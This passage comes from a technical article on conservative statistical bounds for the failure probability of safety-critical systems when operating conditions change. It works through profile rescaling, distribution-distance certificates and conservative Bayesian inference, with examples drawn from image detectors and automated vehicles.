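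If the mix turns out as expected, this protection raises the bound only slightly, from 0.00067 for 4,500 tests in the expected proportions to 0.00083 for the padded plan.

For very rare classes, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum number of tests per class. With 50 rare classes and a minimum of five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a risk bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence. But five tests in a plan of that size keep the bound valid only if the class makes up no more than about 0.1% of demands. If the assessor knows nothing about the mix, each class needs as many tests as a whole system would. For a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, that means about 15,000 tests for five classes and about 96,000 for the 32 combinations of driving conditions that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish.

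An earlier formula, which Ehrenberger published in 2013, gives a much lower bound for a changed mix: ln(1/α) times the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>*²/*n<sub>i</sub>*. That sum is an average of the ratios *p<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*, weighted by the shares *p<sub>i</sub>*, so it is too low unless the ratios are all equal for the classes that occur. For the changed mix in the table it gives 0.006, far below the exact 0.0401. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.0021, which seems to leave out the logarithm.)

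### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A bound of 0.05 is the highest pfd consistent with the record, and the true value may be much lower. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, object that conservative bounds require longer and more expensive testing than accurate estimates would. They put a Dirichlet distribution on the class shares and a Beta distribution on each class's failure rate, and update both as the system runs. To get the expected pfd, they multiply each class's expected share by its expected failure rate and add the results.

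With a uniform prior for the failure rate of each of the five classes, this method gives an expected pfd of 0.0016 for the original mix and 0.014 for the changed one. The increase is ninefold instead of 51-fold, but class 3 still causes nearly all of it. After six passes, a uniform prior gives that class an expected failure rate of 1 in 8, and a more optimistic prior would give a lower rate. The estimate for the changed mix therefore depends mostly on the prior for class 3, which six tests have barely altered.

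Empirical studies differ on how much errors in the profile matter. According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, Musa found that in 99.4% of the configurations he studied, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile. Chen and colleagues found that the two errors grew in proportion to each other. Pietrantuono and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of models and case studies. Results like Musa's suggest that a 51-fold increase is unusual, but an assessor cannot tell from them whether her own system is an exception.

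### Classes that already have failures

Bishop and Povyakalo's derivation requires a test record with no failures. The detector for driving scenes missed people in every kind of weather, so an assessor has to bound its miss rate separately for each kind of weather and combine the results.

If each of three upper bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, splits the 5% equally among the bounds. Each is then allowed a 1.67% chance of error, and all three hold together with at least 95% confidence. The table shows both versions of the bounds for the three classes from the detector's test record, computed with the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method. The last column gives an invented range for each class's share in the foggy town, assuming no other conditions occur there.

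| Conditions | Observed miss rate | Upper bound, 95% each | Upper bound, 95% jointly | Share in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 35.0% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 50–95% |
| Rain, night | 41.9% | 46.2% | 47.5% | 5–25% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 77.3% | 90.6% | 92.9% | 2–30% |

The shares must lie in their ranges and add up to 1, and the assessor wants the mix with the highest miss rate. Both the conditions and the miss rate are linear in the shares, so this is a linear programming problem, as *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) notes for credal sets of this type in general. With only a range for each share, she can solve it by hand:

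- She gives every class its minimum share: 50%, 5% and 2%, which leaves 43% to distribute.
- Fog has the highest miss rate, so she raises it to its maximum of 30%, which leaves 15%.
- Rain at night comes next, and takes the remaining 15%, for a total of 20%.

The worst mix is therefore 50% clear, 20% rain and 30% fog, and the detector misses at most about 56% of people. If she took the observed miss rates as exact, the upper bound would be 49%, and filling the classes in the opposite order would give a lower bound of 36%. Filling the classes in order may fail if she knows something that links them, such as "fog is at least twice as common as rain at night", but a linear programming solver can handle both cases.

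Some limits in such a list cannot be reached. Clear weather cannot have a share of 95%, because rain and fog together make up at least 7% of conditions, so its real maximum is 93%. The highest reachable share of any class is the smaller of its stated maximum and 1 minus the sum of the other classes' minimums, a rule that *CreINNs* (2024) takes from De Campos and colleagues. For a clean record, the assessor needs only these reachable maximums, which she substitutes for *p<sub>i</sub>* in Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, because the worst mix gives the worst class its largest possible share.

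Separate bounds for many classes require more examples or become looser. *ShiftGuard* (2026) certifies rules for when to accept an image classifier's answer. It splits a 5% allowance for false bounds among 315 bounds so that the user can choose a rule after seeing the results. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% then takes 171 error-free examples, compared with 59 for a single bound. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) applies a similar correction to groups of clinical cases. With the correction, 42 cases without an error give an upper bound of 21.6%, compared with 6.9% for a single 95% bound.

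Adding up separate bounds also assumes that every class's failure rate is at its upper bound at once. For the five classes with no recorded failures and a matching profile, the separate 99% bounds add up to a pfd of about 0.007, seven times the 0.001 that the shared budget gives. The shared budget excludes combinations in which all five rates are that high, because a record with no failures would then be almost impossible.

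### When the new mix is itself an estimate

If the ranges for the town's weather come from a year of records, they too have some chance of being wrong. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, split the error allowance equally between the estimated mix and the failure rates. They weight each test by how common its kind of input is in use relative to testing. Since each weight is known only as an interval, they give failed tests their highest possible weight and passed tests their lowest.

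They also choose relevant tests at random, keeping each one with a probability proportional to its weight. If *b* is the largest weight, they keep *N*/*b* tests on average, which is again 59 in the five-class example. When some of the tests failed, this selection can give a much tighter bound than multiplying the original bound by *b*, because it uses the class where each failure happened instead of assuming that every failure happened in the class that grew the most.

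Park and colleagues tested their method on DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs, sketches and infographics. The classifier gives a set of possible labels for each image, and fails if the set does not contain the right one. A standard method designed to fail on at most 10% of images failed on 9.4% of the full mix of styles, but on 36.3% of infographics. Their method failed on 7.8% of infographics, but its sets contained 216 labels on average instead of 36. On clip art, their method needed about 26 labels, while multiplying by *b* produced sets of all 345.

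To estimate the weights, Park and colleagues sorted the images into ten groups with a second classifier and also had to assume that the frequencies of different inputs vary smoothly within each group. The assessor of the foggy town can skip this step by using a weather log, but only if the detector's performance depends on the weather categories in the log.

### Failures that cluster inside a class

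*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) introduced the idea of rescaling a bound. It classifies demands by the sections of code they execute. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the probability that it survives *T* tests and then causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)<sup>*T*</sup>. This is less than 1/(e*T*) for any λ, so a program with *F* faults has a failure probability below *F*/(e*T*) on the next test. If users run a section of code ten times as often as testers did, Bishop multiplies the bound for a fault in that section by ten. He assumes that faults are equally likely in every line, and averages the multipliers over the program.

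He tried this on a reactor shutdown program with 12 known faults. Testing the program mostly on central input values and then using it mostly on extreme ones gave a scale factor of 346. After testing on evenly spread inputs, neither of the other two profiles raised the bound by more than 21%. He also calculated the program's failure probability from the measured rates of the known faults. It stayed within the rescaled bounds when he switched between central and evenly spread inputs.

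Bishop saw a weakness in his own assumption, because inputs that cause failures can become more common within a section of code even if users run that section no more often. The same can happen within any class of demands. Pietrantuono and colleagues assume that the profile inside each class stays the same, but say such assumptions are often convenient and possibly incorrect.

The assumption is easier to defend for a reactor than for images, because each class of reactor demand is a physical event. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give the examples of coolant loss, pump failure and control rod failure, each of which affects the plant's temperature, pressure and neutron flux differently. "Fog" is a label that people chose for images, and a neural network may perform very differently on two images that share it. Grouping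 images by the code they execute does not help either, because a typical network performs much the same operations on every image.

Suppose a detector passes 300 tests in fog, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on its probability of failure in fog. The assessor doesn't know that it always fails when the sun is low behind the fog, a condition found in 0.5% of foggy test images. The detector has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests despite this flaw. If the sun is low in 20% of foggy demands in the town, the detector fails on at least 20% of them. If a tenth of the town's demands occur in fog, its overall probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at least 0.02. Adding more fog images from the same source would reveal the problem only if some of them included a low sun.

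Smaller classes leave less room for such clusters. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide a classifier's inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate each cell's failure rate by sampling inputs from it, and weight these rates by an estimated operational profile. For a toy problem where each input is two numbers between 0 and 1, this takes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. A third number would raise the count to more than 15 million, and an image consists of thousands of numbers. For images, they therefore compress the data to a smaller set of features and evaluate only a sample of cells.

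Most cells contain no data, and so no labelled examples. In the toy problem, Dong and colleagues treat the label that the classifier gives most often to random inputs from a cell as the correct one, assuming that the classifier does better than chance. If the classifier is consistently wrong in a cell, this procedure counts its errors as successes. They also assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, so the question of what happens inside a class arises again inside each cell.

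The classes must also cover every condition without overlapping. Rain and night can occur together, so the assessor needs a separate class for each combination, and each new distinction between conditions multiplies the number of classes to test. An untested class adds its whole share of demands to the bound, so the assessor can account for it only if she knows it exists and can put an upper limit on that share.

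Finally, all the tests must be of the same system, so the counts *n<sub>i</sub>* return to zero whenever the developer retrains it. Rerunning stored images takes little effort, but each new version gets another chance to pass by luck. To allow for ten versions at 95% confidence overall, the assessor must replace ln(1/0.05) with ln(10/0.05), which requires about 77% more tests. This correction is enough only if the developer learns nothing about a failed version except that it failed. If the developer sees which images caused the failures, he can train the next version to pass them, and the assessor then needs new images.

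## What can be bounded when the differences cannot be listed?

The class-based bounds need a list of classes, tests in each class, and a failure rate that stays the same within each class. On open roads an assessor may have none of these. She can instead set a limit on how far the overall distribution of conditions in use may be from the test distribution, without saying where the two differ. The distributions within that limit form a credal set, and her upper bound is the highest failure probability under any distribution in the set.

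*P* is the distribution of demands in testing, *Q* is their distribution in use, and *F* is the set of demands on which the system fails. The tested risk is *q* = *P*(*F*), and the goal is an upper bound on *Q*(*F*). For now, a "demand" includes everything that determines whether the system fails, such as the whole image and the correct answer.

### Three ways to limit the difference

The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. If this distance is at most *d*, the difference for the event *F* is also at most *d*, so

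*Q*(*F*) ≤ *q* + *d*.

No lower bound would be valid for the whole set, because one of its members moves a share *d* of all demands from successes to failures.

Alternatively, the assessor may be able to argue that no event is more than Γ times as likely in use as in testing. Applied to *F*, this gives

*Q*(*F*) ≤ Γ*q*.

Bishop and Povyakalo's scale factor *S* is a Γ of this kind. They calculate it from a list of classes, although the limit itself does not require such a list.

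Γ has no finite value if some demands in use could never have occurred in testing. Suppose that a share *u* of demands is wholly new in this sense and the rest follow the test distribution. In the worst case, the system fails on every new demand and on a fraction *q* of the others:

*Q*(*F*) ≤ *u* + (1 − *u*)*q*.

Statisticians call this the contamination model. For a tested risk of 0.001, the three limits give:

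| Limit on the difference | Bound on the risk in use | Bound if the tested risk were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.1 |
| No event more than 2 times as likely | 0.002 | 0 |
| No event more than 10 times as likely | 0.010 | 0 |
| At most 1% of demands wholly new | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| At most 10% of demands wholly new | 0.101 | 0.1 |

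The last column shows why additive bounds work poorly for rare failures. Even a system that never fails under test conditions gets a bound of *d* or *u*, so claiming a risk of 0.001 requires a *d* below 0.001. If it rains on 20% of test trips and 20.2% of trips in use, *d* is already at least 0.002, which rules out the claim even though such a small change in the weather can hardly matter. The resulting bound is vacuous, meaning that it is valid but too wide to support any decision.

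*Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019) studies a family of upper probabilities that contains all three bounds. Each multiplies the original probability by a number *b*, adds a constant *c*, and caps the result at 1. In the paper's motivating example, a bookmaker who raises every fair price by the same percentage (the pari-mutuel model, which comes from horse racing) earns almost nothing on very unlikely outcomes and may not cover the fixed cost of handling the bet. Adding *c* to every price solves this, because the price then never falls below *c*. A safety assessor has the opposite interest, because the failures she cares about are the unlikely outcomes.

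She can also combine two limits in the family. If a share *u* of demands is wholly new, and nothing among the rest is more than Γ times as likely as in testing, the risk in deployment is at most *u* + (1 − *u*)Γ*q*, where *q* is the tested risk. With *u* = 0.0005, Γ = 3 and *q* = 0.001, the bound is 0.0035.

Total variation also doesn't show which classes have become more or less frequent. In Bishop and Povyakalo's five-class example, the distance is 0.1 and the bound is 0.101 whichever class gains 0.1 from class 5. Multiplying by Γ instead gives a bound of 0.0023 if class 1 gains, and 0.051 only if the rarely tested class 3 gains.

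For common failures, adding the distance gives the lower bound instead. When fog rises from 2% of the test images to 30% in the foggy town, Γ is 15 and the distance is 0.28. The detector's tested miss rate was about 36%, so multiplying by 15 gives more than 100%, while adding 28 percentage points gives 64%. (The class-by-class calculation gave 48%.) With these two limits, the multiplied bound is lower only for tested risks below 2%. An assessor who can justify both limits may use whichever bound is lower.

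An assessor can estimate *u*, the probability that a demand in use is new, without running the system. She collects records of demands from the place of use and asks experts whether each one could have come up in testing. If none of 3,000 independent records is new, *u* is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, by the same formula that applies to a test record with no failures. She therefore needs as many records to show that new demands are rare as she would need tests to show that failures are equally rare. The experts must also recognise new demands, and they might mistake a low sun behind fog for ordinary fog. Assuming that the system fails on every new demand is pessimistic, and a runtime monitor that hands unfamiliar demands to a backup might justify a less pessimistic assumption.

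### Moving every demand a little

None of these limits accounts for how similar two demands are. If every test took place at 10°C and every demand in use occurs at 11°C, the two distributions have no temperature in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Wasserstein distances instead measure how far demands have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

In the strictest version, no demand moves further than β. Every failing demand in use then started out within β of where it ended, so in testing it lay either in the failure region or within β of its edge. Write *F*<sub>β</sub> for the failure region enlarged by this margin:

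*Q*(*F*) ≤ *P*(*F*<sub>β</sub>).

To apply this, the assessor counts near misses as failures. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 braking tests, 3 end in a collision and another 17 end with the vehicle less than a metre from the obstacle. If the roads in use lengthen any stopping distance by at most a metre, all 20 could be collisions, so the collision rate rises from 0.03% to at most 0.2%, before any allowance for chance. To calculate this bound, the assessor needs to know how close each vehicle came to the obstacle, not just whether it collided.

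A more common version limits only the average movement, which can be at most *w*. At most a fraction *w*/*r* of the demands can then move further than *r*, so *Q*(*F*) ≤ *P*(*F<sub>r</sub>*) + *w*/*r* for any *r* she chooses. This bound again has an additive term, so it has the same problem with rare failures.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict version to decide when a vehicle should switch from a fast controller to a safe one. For each possible switching time, the software simulates many runs with random disturbances and calculates each run's safety margin. It counts every run whose margin is below *L*β, where the Lipschitz constant *L* limits how quickly the margin can change as the disturbances change. It then picks the latest switching time with an acceptable bound. The paper tests the method on models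 of a racing car and an F-16 fighter jet.

The paper assumes that β is known and suggests treating it as a tuning parameter if it is not. Tuning β is reasonable for a designer who wants to trade speed against caution, but it doesn't help an assessor, who needs evidence that the true distribution lies within β of the simulated one.

For a detector that works on images, both the distance and *L* are hard to determine. Pixel differences are a poor measure of distance, because shifting a camera by one pixel changes many pixel values but hardly matters, while changing a few pixels can turn an empty road into one with a distant child. Computing *L* exactly is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, so no efficient method is known. A looser upper limit on *L* is still valid, but it can enlarge the failure region until it includes most of the tests.

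### A certificate that needs only test results

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid both problems by using a distance that depends only on probabilities. Their method needs no knowledge of a model's internals. The Hellinger distance *H* between *P* and *Q* satisfies

1 − *H*² = Σ √(*P*(*z*) *Q*(*z*)),

where the sum runs over all demands *z*. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no demand in common.

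A little geometry explains the bound. List the square roots of all the probabilities in a distribution. Their squares add up to 1, so the list is an arrow of length 1 in a space with one direction for each demand. The sum above is the cosine of the angle θ between the arrows for *P* and *Q*. The tested risk *q* is the squared length of the part of *P*'s arrow that lies along failing demands, so *q* = sin²φ, where φ is the angle between that arrow and the space of successful demands. Turning from *P* to *Q* adds at most θ to this angle, which gives

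*Q*(*F*) ≤ sin²(φ + θ)

as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. Weber and colleagues derive the result from a determinant and write it without angles, but the two formulas are equal.

For a tested risk of 0.001, a Hellinger distance of *H* = 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.0021, and *H* = 0.1 gives about 0.030. Two distributions with *H* = 0.1 can be as much as 0.14 apart in total variation, and using that distance alone would give a bound of 0.142. The Hellinger bound is tighter because Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities. Raising an event's probability from 0.001 to 0.101 changes its square root by 0.29, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 changes it by only 0.07, so a given Hellinger distance allows a smaller increase in probability for a rare event than for a common one.

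Even a system with no tested risk gets a bound of roughly 2*H*², or 0.02 for *H* = 0.1. The certificate is also looser than the bound a more specific assumption would give. If 1% of demands are wholly new, *H* is about 0.071 and the bound is 0.017, compared with 0.011 from the contamination formula.

Weber and colleagues ran one experiment in which the worst case occurs. They trained a classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the low digits coloured green and the high ones red. It learned the colours instead of the shapes, so it was perfect on the training images and failed when the colours were swapped. If a share *u* of images has swapped colours and the classifier gets all of those wrong, its error rate is *u*, which is exactly what the formula gives. They also drew 100,000 random changes in the mix of labels for a set of photographs and a set of reviews. The errors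 stayed within the certified limits, usually with a clear gap, partly because random changes are seldom the worst possible ones.

The paper reported the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. To allow for chance, Weber and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when failures are rare. After 4,603 tests without a failure, it would give an upper bound of 0.022 on the tested risk with 99% confidence, while the exact calculation gives 0.001. An assessor can put the exact figure into the formula instead.

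### Where does the distance come from?

Test results alone cannot determine *d*, Γ, *u*, β or *H*. Weber and colleagues call estimating *H* from data largely an open problem and treat it as separate from the one they study.

A sample of test images and a sample of images from the town will have no image in common, so comparing them directly gives the maximum distance even if both come from the same source. The assessor therefore has to sort demands into categories and compare the shares. Sorting can hide differences within a category, so the distance between the two sets of shares may be much smaller than the distance between the full distributions, and is never larger. The risk bound, however, requires a figure at least as large as the full distance. The two distances are equal if the demands inside each category are distributed alike in testing and in use, which is also the assumption behind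 the class-based bound.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose using such a comparison to measure how well a suite of driving scenarios represents the conditions of use. They calculate the total variation distance between the suite's shares of their 32 categories and the shares in an estimated profile of use. In their example, they generate 1,600 scenarios and deliberately favour hard conditions, with weights such as 1.4 for bad weather and 1.25 for night. The distance is between 0.0011 and 0.0045 for prior strengths from 5 to 20, and they conclude that the suite is highly representative. If the largest of these distances is accurate, a risk of 0.001 in testing would mean a risk of at most 0.0055 in use.

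The small distance seems to be built into the example, though. The paper describes no separate sample of real driving, and it uses the same symbol for the suite's counts and for the observed counts that update the prior. If these are the same numbers, the estimated profile is mostly the suite itself. With a prior of strength *n*<sub>0</sub>, the suite's own profile has a weight of 1,600/(*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1,600) and the prior mean has the rest, so the measured distance is

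*n*<sub>0</sub>/(*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1,600) × (distance between the suite and the prior mean).

The reported figures can test this reading:

| Prior strength | Reported distance | Weight on the prior mean | Implied distance between suite and prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.00312 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.00621 | 0.365 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.01235 | 0.366 |

Such close agreement would be unlikely if the observed counts had come from anywhere else. The fit is worse for a fourth value, at a strength of 15, where the paper gives 0.0031 and the formula gives 0.0034. On this reading, no suite of 1,600 scenarios could score worse than 20/1,620, or about 0.012, even if it shared no category with the prior. The suite in the example lies about 0.37 from the prior mean, which is the only description of real driving that did not come from the suite.

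Even the 0.37 is doubtful, because the suite is only about 0.11 from the prior mean under the paper's own probabilities and weights. The example shows how to calculate the measure, but it is not evidence that a distance of 0.005 is achievable. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to address the dependence between the two profiles, which they say often come from the same limited data.

The same probabilities suggest that total variation is the wrong measure for this purpose anyway. Suppose that real driving follows the prior mean. The most under-tested category, fast driving on a clear highway by day in light traffic, is then only 1.5 times as common in use as in the suite. If the failure rate in each category is the same in testing and in use, a tested risk of 0.001 means a risk of at most 0.0015 in use. The total variation bound is about 0.11, because it counts the suite's extra scenarios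 at night and in bad weather as a defect. Extra tests of one kind do harm only by leaving too few of another, and Γ measures that shortage.

Sampling error is a further obstacle. If the assessor recorded 1,600 real trips and sorted them into the 32 categories, the recorded shares would differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of about 0.05 on average. Reducing this distance to 0.001 would take more than four million trips, whereas 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to bound the tested risk at 0.001. The reported interval omits this error because it compares the suite only with the mean of each estimated profile.

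Loureiro and Cunis (2026), in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, bound risk without using a distance between distributions. They take the worst case over all distributions of a system's starting state that have given moments, such as a mean and a variance, or moments within given ranges. A textbook inequality shows the idea in one dimension. If a vehicle stops on average 10 metres short of an obstacle, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the chance of a collision is at most 1/(1 + 10²), or about 0.0099, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the distribution were normal, the chance would be less than one in a billion billion. Loureiro and Cunis carry such bounds through a system's equations of motion, and one of their case studies is an orbiting object. A mean is easier to estimate than a distance between distributions, but their method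 needs equations for the whole system, which nobody has for traffic in fog.

### The same input with a different outcome

So far, a demand has included everything that determines whether the system fails. In practice, people measure distances between inputs, such as weather logs or unlabelled images, and these distances do not capture changes in the system's behaviour. If the town's weather matches the test weather exactly but a smeared lens doubles the miss rate, the measured distance is 0 and the bound *q* + 0 is wrong.

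Comparing whole images instead of weather logs would reveal the smeared lens, because smeared images look different. A fixed, deterministic network can then do worse on a given image only if the correct answer for that image has changed, for example because the town counts a cyclist as a person and the test labels did not. Unlabelled images would not reveal such a change, however many were collected.

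*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that take labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the place of use. Each algorithm either rejects the task or returns a model with a guaranteed bound on its error there. If the inputs have the same distribution in both places, the algorithm must accept with high probability, even if every correct answer has changed. The bound still holds because it includes the smallest combined error that any single model of the chosen type could achieve in both places. This term is large if the answers in the two places contradict each other. But its size depends on labels from the place of use, which the algorithm does not receive, so the user cannot tell from an acceptance whether the bound is low enough to be useful.

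In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) allow both the inputs and the labelling to vary by building a credal set from a list of possible input distributions and a list of possible labelling rules, such as those of different annotators. Each pair of an input distribution and a rule gives one joint distribution of inputs and labels. If two pairs share the rule, the total variation distance between their joint distributions equals the distance between their input distributions. If they share the input distribution, it equals the average disagreement between their rules. If both differ, it is at most the sum of these two quantities. The assessor can average the disagreement over whichever of the two input distributions gives the smaller figure.

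The average disagreement depends on the inputs. Suppose that two annotators disagree about 2% of the people in clear images and 30% of those in fog. With 2% fog, as in the developer's tests, they disagree on 2.6% of people, so the choice of annotator seems unimportant. With 30% fog, as in the town, they disagree on 10.4%. Venkatesh and colleagues call this a gating effect, because the environment controls how much of the disagreement appears. In one simulation, they moved a pair of input distributions along a line. The distance between the two distributions stayed at about 0.38, but the joint distance rose sharply when the inputs reached the stretch where the two labelling rules disagreed.

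The limits held on all 40,000 pairs of simulated joint distributions tested. All the experiments are synthetic, and the method requires someone to list the plausible environments and labelling rules in advance. The limits therefore do not cover an annotation guideline that nobody thought to include, much as the class-based bound does not cover an unlisted class.

Disagreement between annotators can at least be measured when the inputs stay the same. By Venkatesh and colleagues' formula, if ten annotators all label the same set of about 375 images, the largest disagreement between any two of them can be estimated to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 0.001 would take about 3.7 million images. The disagreement is then added to the risk bound, like any total variation distance. On a yes-or-no question, two annotators who each make independent mistakes 5% of the time disagree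 on 9.5% of the images. For the added term to stay below 0.001, each could mislabel at most about one image in 2,000.

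## How much does safe operation in one environment count in another?

A distance between two environments counts every difference as a possible harm, even if the new environment is easier. Suppose an automated vehicle has driven safely all winter and the operator wants to keep it on the road in summer. With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor can give the winter record partial weight instead of counting it in full or discarding it. She states how confident she is that summer is no worse than winter, then calculates the lowest confidence in the vehicle's safety that is consistent with this belief and the test records from both seasons.

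### The worst prior for a single environment

An assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior, but she may have grounds for a single statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001", based on how the developer built and checked the system. CBI takes the credal set of all priors that agree with that statement, updates each on the test results, and reports the lowest resulting confidence in the claim.

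Write ε for the level in her prior statement, θ for her confidence in it, and *p* for the pfd she wants to claim, which is larger than ε. After *n* tests without a failure, the weight on each possible pfd *x* shrinks by a factor of (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A sceptic who wants the lowest confidence in the claim would arrange the weights as follows:

- The weight θ must lie between 0 and ε, where it supports the claim. She puts it all at ε, where the clean record shrinks it most.
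- The weight 1 − θ must lie above ε. She puts it all just above *p*, where it counts against the claim and the clean record shrinks it least.

The worst prior therefore has only two points, and the confidence it gives is

θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

With ε = 0.0001, *p* = 0.001 and θ = 0.8, 200 passes raise the confidence from 80% to 82.7%. Reaching 95% takes 1,731 passes, or 830 if θ is 0.9. The classical formula, which uses no prior evidence, requires 2,995 passes for the same 95% confidence. No number of passes supports a claim stricter than ε, because all the favourable prior probability may lie exactly at ε.

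Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this formula to road testing in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. RAND researchers calculated that an automated vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than theirs. CBI requires 69 million miles if the prior confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. The two methods require the same mileage when the prior confidence is about 49%.

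After a fatality, the worst prior puts the favourable weight at the lowest rate that the assessor has not ruled out, instead of at ε, because a fatality is almost impossible at a rate near zero. Zhao and colleagues set this lower limit at 10<sup>−15</sup> per mile, since tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. By their formula, a vehicle that had a fatality just after reaching 69 million safe miles would need about 1.5 billion more safe miles to restore the claim. If the limit were zero, no number of miles would restore it.

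The worst prior also depends on what the assessor wants to calculate. After the 200 passes above, the chance that the next demand fails could be as high as 0.00052, under a prior that puts the unfavourable weight at a pfd of about 0.0055. An assessor who reused the prior with that weight just above 0.001 would calculate 0.00026, half the true worst case. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore describe the conservatism of CBI as "relative, not absolute". They also stress that a worst prior is one that the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out, not one she believes. If she can justify statements about more and narrower ranges of the pfd, the worst case approaches the answer from an ordinary, complete prior.

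### Moving to a second city

Zhao and colleagues also consider a vehicle that has driven without a fatality in City A and is about to move to City B. The assessor keeps her 90% confidence that the vehicle meets the strict target in City A. She adds a second statement: with confidence φ, the fatality rate in B is no higher than in A. After 69 million safe miles in A, enough to establish the claim there, the vehicle still needs the following safe miles in B:

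| Confidence φ that B is no worse | Safe miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 177 million |

(The last figure follows from their formula; their text gives around 170 million.) If she is certain that B is no worse, every mile in A counts as a mile in B. But if she is 80% confident of this, B needs far more miles than the 69 million A needed with no earlier record.

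This is because her only prior statement about B compares it with A. The worst prior gives a weight of 0.2 to a vehicle that is almost perfect in A and slightly too dangerous in B, and safe miles in A do not reduce that weight. By the same formula, the requirement for B remains at least about 161 million miles, however far the vehicle drives in A.

### Winter and summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, supply the missing statement. Their example is a vehicle that stays in one city while the seasons change, and a demand is one driving scenario. The assessor makes three statements before seeing any test results:

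- She is 80% confident that the winter pfd is at most 0.0001.
- She is 80% confident that the summer pfd is at most 0.0001.
- She is 90% confident that the summer pfd is no higher than the winter pfd.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the worst-case confidence that the summer pfd is at most 0.001. With 200 safe summer scenarios and no winter driving, it is 0.844. It rises to about 0.899 after 1,000 safe winter scenarios and then levels off. The paper omits the proof of its theorem for brevity and refers to similar proofs in earlier papers.

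Neither number is a lower bound under the three statements. Without winter driving, the formula for a single environment already gives 0.827. The following prior shows what happens as winter driving accumulates:

| Prior weight | Winter pfd | Summer pfd | Weight after 1,000 winter scenarios | Weight after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.847 | 0.755 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
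| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 | 0.112 | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.000 |

The last two columns also include the 200 safe summer scenarios. This prior satisfies all three statements. The winter pfd is at most 0.0001 in the first and third rows, which have a total weight of 0.8. The summer pfd is at most 0.0001 in the first two rows, which also have a total weight of 0.8. Summer is worse than winter only in the third row, so the weight on "no worse" is 0.9. The claim holds only in the first two rows, so confidence in it is 0.847 after 1,000 winter scenarios and 0.755 after 10,000.

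No prior that satisfies the statements gives a worse result. Let *r* be the weight on vehicles that meet the level of 0.0001 in winter but not in summer. Summer is worse than winter for all of these, so *r* is at most 0.1. The weight on vehicles that meet the level in both seasons is 0.8 − *r*. A larger *r* takes weight from those vehicles and allows more weight on vehicles for which the claim is false and which the winter record cannot count against. The sceptic therefore chooses *r* = 0.1, which fixes the other three weights at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. Within each group, she chooses the pfds as she did for a single environment.

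The published figures of 0.844 and 0.899 are therefore either wrong or depend on a further constraint that the paper does not state. The paper's weaker finding still holds: 500 safe winter scenarios raise confidence above the prior 80% before any summer driving, to 0.806 in the worst case.

### How more safe driving can lower confidence

After 200 safe summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence is 0.827. A single safe winter scenario lowers it to 0.807. Confidence returns to 0.827 after about 380 winter scenarios, peaks at about 0.858 after about 2,200, and then falls towards zero as winter driving continues.

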